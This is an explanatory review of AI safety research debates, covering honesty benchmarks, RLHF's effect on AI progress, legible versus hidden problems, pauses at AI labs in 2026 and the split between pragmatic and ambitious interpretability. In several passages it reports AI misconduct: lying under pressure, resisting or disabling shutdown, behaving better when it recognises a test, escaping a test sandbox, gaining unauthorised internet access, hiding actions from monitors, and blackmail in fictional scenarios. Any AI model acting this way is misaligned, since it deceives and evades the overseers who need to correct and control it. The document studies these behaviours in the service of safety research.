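In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on *Safetywashing*, designed an honesty test that would not reward knowledge. They first gave a model a task with a reason to misstate a fact, such as writing a press statement that would read better with a false figure. They then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it consistently gave as the truth. They counted the model as inaccurate if its neutral answers were wrong, and as lying if its statement in the task contradicted those answers. Across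 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60, so models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often under pressure.

Studies of *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with software or machines, mostly find that more capable agents are only slightly more likely to behave safely. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) describes eight agents that operate smartphone apps. Their performance on ordinary tasks was closely related to whether they managed to take any relevant action at a risky moment (0.91), but only weakly to whether that action was safe (0.24). An agent that cannot find the payment button will not send money to a fraudster, so a test that counts only harmful actions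 would wrongly rate it as cautious.

A strong model can also seem more cautious than it is because it is more competent. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning for robots. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent, but a separate measure of how safely the models planned rose only from 38 to 57 per cent. Suppose 10 per cent of a small model's plans work and 40 per cent of those are safe, while for a large model the figures are 90 and 50 per cent. The share of plans that both work and are safe rises from 4 to 45 per cent, almost entirely because more plans work. The share that work but are dangerous also rises, from 6 to 45 per cent.

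Very recent models also fit the pattern. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on human-rights scenarios. GPT-6.1 Sol had by far the highest capability score but barely beat a much less capable model at avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on harm avoidance.

By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that stronger models were generally safer on long computer tasks, especially among companies' closed models, though the open ones still took unsafe steps and could be manipulated. It lists the companies' safety training among the likely reasons. This complicates all these comparisons, because a company with an excellent model may also have a large safety team, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of the model's capability from the effect of the team's work.

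Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recognised harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless. The correlation between this rate and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.85 across nine models but 0.16 across 20. The smartphone result comes from only eight agents, and by the usual formula its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81. That result is weak evidence on its own, but the larger studies also show that greater capability does not reliably make a model behave more safely.

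### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

None of these comparisons reveals whether safety work itself makes AI more capable. The best-known argument about that concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method that safety researchers helped to develop and that became part of how companies train chatbots. In its usual form it has four steps:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. Asked a question, it may continue with more questions, because many documents do.
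2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it writes answers the reward model scores highly.

A common formula for the third step turns the scores *r* of two answers into a prediction about which one people will choose:

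P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. Training changes the scores until these predictions match the choices people made. The reward model can then replace human raters and score far more answers than they could read.

Training a model on human preferences is direct safety work because it makes the model do more of what people want. It also makes the model a better product, because people prefer answers that are correct and useful as well as harmless, and the training rewards all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave this kind of work as an example of a predictable capabilities externality in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

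### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, defended that work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had never expected the basic method to be enough, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well until nobody could stop it. Many researchers thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. Christiano wanted to build the simple version, see where it broke and use what he learned to develop better methods. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

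He also thinks researchers learn more from a working system than from arguments about a hypothetical one. In his post, he rejects the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and asks researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses.

Critics say that RLHF made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano replies that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small. He adds that other techniques worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He compares holding RLHF back to lobbying for more painful taxes in the hope that voters will reject new ones.

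He also argues that delay now could mean faster progress later. If chatbots had stayed awkward, investors would have underestimated the models for longer, then increased spending more abruptly once they saw what the models could do. Christiano expects most useful safety research to happen when systems are close to dangerous, because researchers can't study the failures that matter until then. On that view, an extra year of slow progress early on is worth less than an extra year near that point.

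In a footnote he added later, Christiano offered what he called wild guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

### The argument over ChatGPT

The first critic in the comments found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He estimated that ChatGPT affected AI research as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, and he credited most of that effect to RLHF.

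Christiano answered that people were impressed because they could talk to ChatGPT directly and easily, and because few had noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on well-written example conversations would have had a similar effect. The critic doubted this, because RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot said, and earlier chatbots had failed partly because they said offensive things.

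Two comparisons bear on this, but neither is conclusive. Days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released a model trained with RLHF, whose predecessor it had trained to imitate highly rated answers. Commenters disagreed about how much better the newer model was, and OpenAI might have changed other things too. A few weeks after Christiano's post, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF could not be a viable product, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how the companies had trained it.

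The two sides' estimates were closer than they first appeared. Later in the thread in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic put total investment in AI at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, counting it very broadly, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that this was plausible and estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, the delay would have been one to four weeks. The critic replied that money attracted by ChatGPT might speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks.

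Another commenter argued that Christiano's work was either pointless or harmful. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that this is a false dilemma, but it exposes a weakness in his defence. If others would have built RLHF a year later, his work allowed an extra year for studying its flaws but also gave companies an extra year of better products. Arguing that others would soon have built it therefore reduces the benefit he can claim as well as the harm.

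### Can researchers separate safety from capability?

Advice to improve the balance between safety and capability is useful only if the two don't always rise together. They do overlap, because a model has to understand a request before it can do what the user intends. Hendrycks and Mazeika also point out that a model that better predicts the effects of its actions can avoid more accidents.

But models of similar ability can behave very differently. Two of the eight smartphone agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5, completed 53.0 and 52.8 per cent of ordinary tasks. When they took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude Opus 4.6 chose safely 88 per cent of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 did so 31 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues found similar differences between developers among models with similar scores on knowledge tests. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail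 someone or leak information, Mistral Large did so in 85 per cent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 per cent. These comparisons show that developers can make a model safer without first making it more capable, though they don't identify which training choices made the difference.

Other critics object that some safety research needs capable models. For example, researchers could not study how a language model deceives its supervisors until language models could sustain a deception. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can let others advance general capabilities and then study the results, and that plenty of neglected problems need no such advance. Relying on others' advances works well for researchers who can use another developer's model, but less well for those who want to create a new example of a dangerous behaviour, as Christiano recommends. One commenter warned him that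 an agent similar enough to a future dangerous system might need some of the same abilities, so building it could advance capabilities directly.

Some companies extend the argument by saying they must build the most capable models because their motives are better than their rivals'. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead. They add that even if one could, spending more on safety research might reduce risk further.

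Christiano's objection to avoiding every externality is more practical. A safety community that refused to work on anything useful might end up doing no engineering, and would then know little about how to put its methods into practice. Usefulness also helps a method spread. Suppose two safety methods each halve the rate of some failure, but every developer adopts the first because it makes the product slightly better, while only one in ten adopts the second because it slows the product down. If the developers are the same size, the first method prevents ten times as many failures. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want safety features to put little burden on developers so that more will adopt them, and they present avoiding externalities as an extra precaution rather than a strict rule.

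How much acceleration would be too much depends on how much a delay would reduce risk. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Bringing advanced AI forward by a week would then add about 0.02 points of risk, and ten weeks would add about 0.19. A safety method that cut the risk by 0.1 points would therefore be worth having if it brought advanced AI forward by one week, but harmful if it did so by ten. Christiano and his critic disagreed by about that much.

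No study has measured how much RLHF, or any other safety method, changed the pace of AI development. A company could test how much more useful a method makes its product by training the same base model with and without it and asking users to compare the results blind. Researchers would still have to estimate how much extra investment followed, how much that investment sped up research, and how soon another developer would have found the same method.

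## Do problems that are easy to see draw effort away from problems that are not?

Safety work could also bring about dangerous AI sooner without making any model more capable. If company leaders are holding a system back because of a problem they know about, solving that problem removes their reason to wait. That is harmless if the system has no other serious flaws, but it may have some they haven't noticed.

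Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, turned this worry into a general argument about what safety researchers should work on. Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it as unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. His argument has five steps:

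1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while an illegible problem remains unsolved.
3. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves researchers less time for the illegible problems, some of which could lead to an existential catastrophe.
5. For people trying to prevent such a catastrophe, work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative expected value. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback.

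Suppose researchers need ten years to solve a hidden problem, and visible problems will delay deployment until year twelve. The researchers will finish in time. But if extra work on the visible problems moves deployment up to year eight, the system will go into use two years before they solve the hidden one.

The extra work does harm only if the hidden problem takes between eight and twelve years to solve. Researchers would solve a five-year problem in time even with the extra work, and they would be too late for a twenty-year problem either way. If the hidden problem is equally likely to take any length of time up to forty years, the chance that it takes between eight and twelve is 10 per cent.

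Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He ranks this above working on illegible problems directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. Once leaders recognise a problem, solving it would speed up deployment, so Dai thinks researchers should then consider moving on to one that is still illegible. One commenter replied that problems usually become legible gradually, and that working on a partly legible problem is a good way to help people see the rest of it.

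### Problems that leaders cannot see

For most AI companies, a model that would help a terrorist build a biological weapon is a legible problem. Dai at first gave no examples of illegible ones, because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. After many requests he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which includes these possibilities:

- People's values developed in familiar conditions and may become unreliable in the very different world that advanced AI creates, much as a model can fail on inputs unlike its training data.
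- AI could give some people enormous power, for instance over future space colonies, and the power might corrupt them or reveal that their values were bad all along.
- AI systems could manipulate people, with or without intending to.
- Much of human morality may come from competition for status, which amplifies random parts of people's values, sometimes with frightening results.
- Advanced AI systems may be so good at coordinating that ever larger organisations win, concentrating resources and power.

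Several of these problems could remain even if every AI system did what its users wanted, as could gradual disempowerment. A commenter noted that some researchers find gradual disempowerment obvious, while others see no problem as long as alignment succeeds. How easy a problem is to see therefore depends on the audience. Safety researchers may know about a flaw that is unknown to the executives who decide when to release a model.

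Dai doubts that anyone could make all these problems clear to the people who matter. He suggests it may be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see, so that they stop treating a list of solved problems as permission to deploy. But a leader who accepted this would still need a way to decide when to deploy, since nobody can show that no hidden problem remains.

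Funders have a related difficulty in telling whether a problem that few people understand is deep or not a problem at all. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems were neglected for good reason, and that Dai's advice could draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. He thought people could postpone most of Dai's philosophical questions until they had built a very capable AI system, provided it was corrigible, but conceded that this raises the question of who would decide how to correct it.

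### False reassurance

At least one concern that was once hypothetical has proved real. Researchers had long predicted that AI systems might recognise tests and behave better during them. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), nobody had observed more than minor signs of this before 2025.

Anthropic then ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's responses to a single pair of contrasting prompts and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that pattern while the model was running, it misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

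The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because the subtracted pattern might also have contained ideas related to bad behaviour, and removing them might have caused some of the misconduct. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, though they also consider current alignment tests highly artificial. The original score of zero was still clearly misleading, because anyone relying on it would have thought a visible problem had been solved when it had only become harder to see.

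This supports Dai's second premise, that leaders may deploy AI systems with a hidden problem unsolved, but it also shows a way to respond. The researchers found the problem while working on a practical question about a current model, the kind of work Dai's critics want to protect.

### Prerequisites and harmful fixes

Researchers may be unable to solve some hidden problems until they have solved visible ones. Dai attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano, who defended RLHF as a step towards supervising systems too capable for people to judge unaided. Aligning today's models is a fairly legible problem, and working on it might provide the knowledge and skills needed for the less legible problem of supervising those systems. Dai answers that researchers should ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

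That reply holds only if the second step follows. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that it mostly never came. The companies adopted RLHF, and in his account Anthropic then handed more and more of the checking to other AI systems without finding a principled way for people to verify the results. Ngo's history is one critic's interpretation, and he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Still, it gives a reason to ask anyone who justifies a project as a prerequisite what the next project is and who is working on it.

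John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a different objection in the comments on Dai's post. He worries that the methods used to solve legible problems often make hidden problems worse, and this concerns him more than the false confidence that progress on legible problems can give people. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which may teach a model to give answers whose flaws people will miss.

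Wentworth is suspicious of arguments that researchers should avoid a real improvement because other people will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the usual case against advancing AI capabilities has the same form, since a more capable system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. If Dai is right, even a perfect fix for a legible problem can do harm by bringing deployment forward, but if only Wentworth is right, researchers can work on legible problems as long as they choose methods that don't conceal other failures.

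Research on a visible problem can also show that it is far from solved. If jailbreaks keep getting past every defence, publishing that result gives policymakers a reason for caution. Dai's argument against solving legible problems applies much less to measuring them honestly.

### Would leaders wait?

Several commenters rejected Dai's first premise, saying they saw plenty of unsolved safety problems and few leaders stopping because of them. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected companies under competitive pressure to deploy a system even if somebody had clearly shown that it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

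Dai answered that his argument could be narrowed to problems that would delay deployment. The narrower argument is easier to defend but applies to fewer cases, because much visible safety work may not affect the release date. Dai had felt uneasy when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter discussed Carlsmith's possible work on the company's *model spec*, a document describing how its models should behave, and thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because the spec was poor. On this view, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, but with a worse spec to guide it.

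A calculation shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose an unsolved visible problem would add 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and an unsolved hidden problem would add 30. If leaders would have waited until year twelve, solving the visible problem early has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the hidden one unsolved at deployment, which adds 3 points of risk on average. If they would have deployed in year eight anyway, solving the visible problem removes 5 points. Let *q* be the chance that they would have deployed anyway. Solving the visible problem lowers the total risk if

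5q > 3(1 − q)

which is true when *q* is above 37.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone can accept most of Dai's reasoning and still favour legible work if leaders are impatient enough.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how impatient leaders are. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment and a hold on the company's largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

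OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported a decision closer to the one in Dai's argument (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

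These decisions count against the claim that leaders never stop for a visible problem. But earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened its formal commitment to stop. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a new policy, in force from 24 February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If two companies with equally serious safety problems both followed that policy, they could both continue because neither had a significant lead.

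The pauses also ended quickly. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had said the September incident happened on the 20th, so this pause lasted at most eleven days. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

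On 22 October two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

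This sequence fits Dai's account quite well. A visible failure stopped the work, which resumed once the company believed it had fixed the flaws it knew about. Someone with different access then described other flaws. But these were security weaknesses, which engineers can recognise and patch once somebody reports them, whereas the problems on Dai's list might remain illegible even after a careful explanation.

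The short pauses also weaken Dai's practical conclusion. If a company can fix a visible problem itself in two weeks, an outside researcher who solves it in advance brings deployment forward by only two weeks. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance that a hidden problem would be solved in those two weeks is about 0.1 per cent, and solving the visible problem lowers total risk if there is even a 1 per cent chance that leaders would otherwise deploy without a fix. His argument would be much stronger if a visible problem ever delayed deployment for years.

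Short pauses may also do little about hidden problems. Dai argues that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, so a pause long enough to deal with one or two of them might still leave people exposed to the others. He expects long pauses to be disproportionately more valuable than short ones.

### The streetlight problem

Researchers might neglect central problems even if no leader ever reacted to their work. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that most of the field chooses problems that are easy to make progress on over those that might determine whether humanity survives. He calls this "streetlighting", after the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

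He explains this partly by selection. One imaginary newcomer studies how to make an AI system reveal what it really knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, has no results to show and moves to governance. Another works on getting AI systems to debate each other, produces some small results and keeps going. Funders can easily see that the second newcomer has made progress on something, but they have trouble telling whether it helps humanity survive.

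Funding decisions could shift a field toward easy problems without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and funders renew grants only for people with results. If 10 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second have results after a year, 5 people remain on hard problems and 35 on easy ones. The share of researchers working on hard problems has fallen from a half to an eighth.

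Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A researcher might realise that a capable AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that its worst failures never appear in the data. She sees no way to begin on that problem, so she returns to an easier one and justifies the switch afterwards. She may say that simpler versions are a useful start, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. A chief executive who wants to be first to build advanced AI also has a reason to prefer the safety expert whose views are most compatible with continuing the work.

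Ngo argues that when researchers judge work by its likely effect on the future, those under pressure can usually find a scenario in which their preferred project helps, because events could unfold in so many ways. He includes himself, writing that the money, prestige and closeness to power of an influential job were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

These explanations are plausible but don't show that the easier research is misguided. Wentworth acknowledges that under his selection model the easy problems could also be the right ones to work on, so the field would look much the same whether he was right or wrong. His psychological explanation is even harder to test, because he expects anyone who loses one justification to find another. He mostly assumes the field is in a poor state and refers readers to other essays for the detailed case.

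One later reviewer disputed his argument, saying he had misjudged the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found his model insightful but thought researchers could also do excellent work by following well-developed curiosity, without aiming at a central problem.

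Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist and to let them form a mostly separate community, where progress on hard problems would earn more respect. That could help if newcomers leave hard problems because they lack the skills to start on them, but it would do less about funders who want results within a year.

### Testing research on current models

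The strongest defence of near-term work comes from researchers who had tried something more ambitious. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind work on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the numbers inside a model to learn how it produces its behaviour. They once hoped to work out a model's entire mechanism, but in December 2025 they announced that they had turned to more limited problems where they could measure progress.

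They now start with a goal that would help people prepare for very capable AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a *proxy task*, an experiment on a current model that should show whether they are getting closer to that goal. One example is removing test recognition from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If success on a proxy task would not convince them that they had made progress towards the goal, they should choose another.

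The team's own experience is the best evidence for this approach. They spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, tools meant to separate a model's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. For months they measured how accurately the pieces reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what an improvement meant or what score would be good enough. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built from these pieces would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. The tools were still useful for discovering unexpected things inside models, but the team decided they didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

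Simple methods can also prevent false alarms. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found that the behaviour came from confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Researchers at another organisation later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

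This experience is a good answer to Wentworth's criticism, because the team used measurable tasks to discover that its favourite method was disappointing. Without such tests, researchers working on a difficult problem can also deceive themselves for years. Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring an open-ended question for about two weeks, then checking for progress. They admit that this might mean missing some major discoveries, and they want part of the field to keep pursuing ambitious work.

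They also acknowledge how proxy tasks can fail. A lie detector that flags only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly in a test and miss a model that plans a deception more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly sympathetic review, treats this as the main danger of their approach, since the harder researchers work to improve a score, the more likely it is to diverge from what they care about. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more pessimistic, arguing that researchers can't pursue both understanding and better scores because work on scores displaces work on understanding.

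### The case for deeper understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. Future AI will probably differ greatly from today's models, and a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao compares relying on such a method to repairing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to predict what will break it.

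Gao, who works at OpenAI, also rejects the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can test a claim that a small part of a model explains some behaviour by disabling everything else and seeing whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 a well-known study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen components, each containing 64 channels of information. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because his group trained new models designed to be easier to understand. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and his colleagues can devise.

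In the comments, a sceptic doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, because an AI system absorbs far more detail about the world than one person can hold in mind. But the sceptic liked most of the research Gao described and thought much of it was more likely to remain useful for very different systems. So in practice, the two camps disagree mainly about how many people should work on each approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that only 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability.

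Ngo went further in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers for a plan that will produce results within ten years steers them away from such discoveries. He also feared that work on current models would shift from making AI safer to producing evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders. On Dai's view, though, persuading leaders that a hidden problem exists may be the most valuable thing a researcher can do.

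Rohin Shah replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from modest improvements. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that the methods would work. Ngo wants methods whose success people can recognise beforehand. A leader who cannot tell whether a safeguard has worked may base the decision to deploy a system on whichever test looks reassuring.

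Deeper scientific understanding would not satisfy Dai either. He told Ngo that curiosity about intelligence had also helped to create powerful AI, and that a curious researcher can easily speed up deployment while hidden problems remain. He similarly criticizes MIRI for mostly warning that misaligned AI will seize power. If somebody solved alignment, the public might see no reason to keep delaying, even though other problems on Dai's list would remain.

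Researchers can at least practise finding problems that nobody has told them about. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues describe, a team trained a model to have a secret goal and asked other researchers to discover it. The exercise was easier than real life because the investigators received data that included some of the suspicious training documents, and some investigators succeeded mostly by searching that data cleverly. A harder version could withhold those documents and include some models with no hidden goal, so that the investigators would also have to decide when to stop looking.

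## Do present harms and future catastrophes compete for attention?

Wei Dai worries that problems leaders can see will draw effort away from those they can't see. Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers have nearly the opposite worry, that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already causing. Many people who fear extinction reply that present harms, though real, are too small to take priority.

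Attention can mean public concern, funding, research time or legislative time, though both sides treat it as something people have to divide. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias. But foundations have limited money, researchers have limited time, and legislatures have limited days for debate, so what they use on one harm isn't available for the other. Public concern may therefore grow for both kinds of harm while money, research and lawmaking still favour one of them.

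### The two complaints

The complaint that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a 2016 article by the researcher Kate Crawford, who called worries about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The complaint spread in 2023, when leading AI scientists and company chiefs signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In response, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Also in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They suspected that the companies would rather discuss those scenarios than the harm their products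 were doing.

A milder version of this criticism comes from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but want policymakers to concentrate on holding people accountable for AI instead of on artificial general intelligence and other "Longtermist Abstractions". Silva (2026) is more radical. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva argues that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that racism against Black people has been catastrophic for centuries, although AI safety researchers classify it as "bias".

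Silva also quotes two prominent people on the other side. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance in 2023, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said he believed machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

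Tegmark's remark is true, but it isn't enough to decide where the next hour of work should go. If nobody knows how to lower the risk of extinction, an hour spent on it may achieve nothing, while an hour spent countering surveillance could protect somebody this year. The critics' complaint that extinction is a distraction is also incomplete, because it can be right only if the risk is small or people can do little about it. Much of the disagreement over attention is about how large the risk is.

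Some engineers also complain that research on present harms is hard to apply. A recommendation that a system should be just or inclusive may be right, but a programmer can't easily turn it into a change in how a model is trained. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

### An experiment on public concern

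*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, on whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. The 10,800 participants were recruited through the paid-research site Prolific. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

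Participants in three of the main groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts, which were about existential risk for one group, immediate harms for another and AI's benefits for the third. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened.

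The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. The last column shows p-values adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence that an effect is not just due to chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
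| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

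In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual significance threshold. The third experiment did not replicate this result. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, estimated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one seems unlikely, though a small drop remains possible.

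The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people give every problem a high score. The first two experiments included rankings as well, but the published test relies on ratings. A newspaper might distract its readers by running a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing can't detect that effect.

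In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. That might be fair if the claim were only about public opinion, but Hanna and Bender were writing about regulators.

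Campaigners have looked for the opposite effect, in which talking about present harms makes people care more about AI in general. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they know the problem well but have a stake in the answer. Greater concern about jobs might also lead voters to demand retraining schemes rather than measures to reduce the risk of extinction.

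### Legislators' time and funders' money

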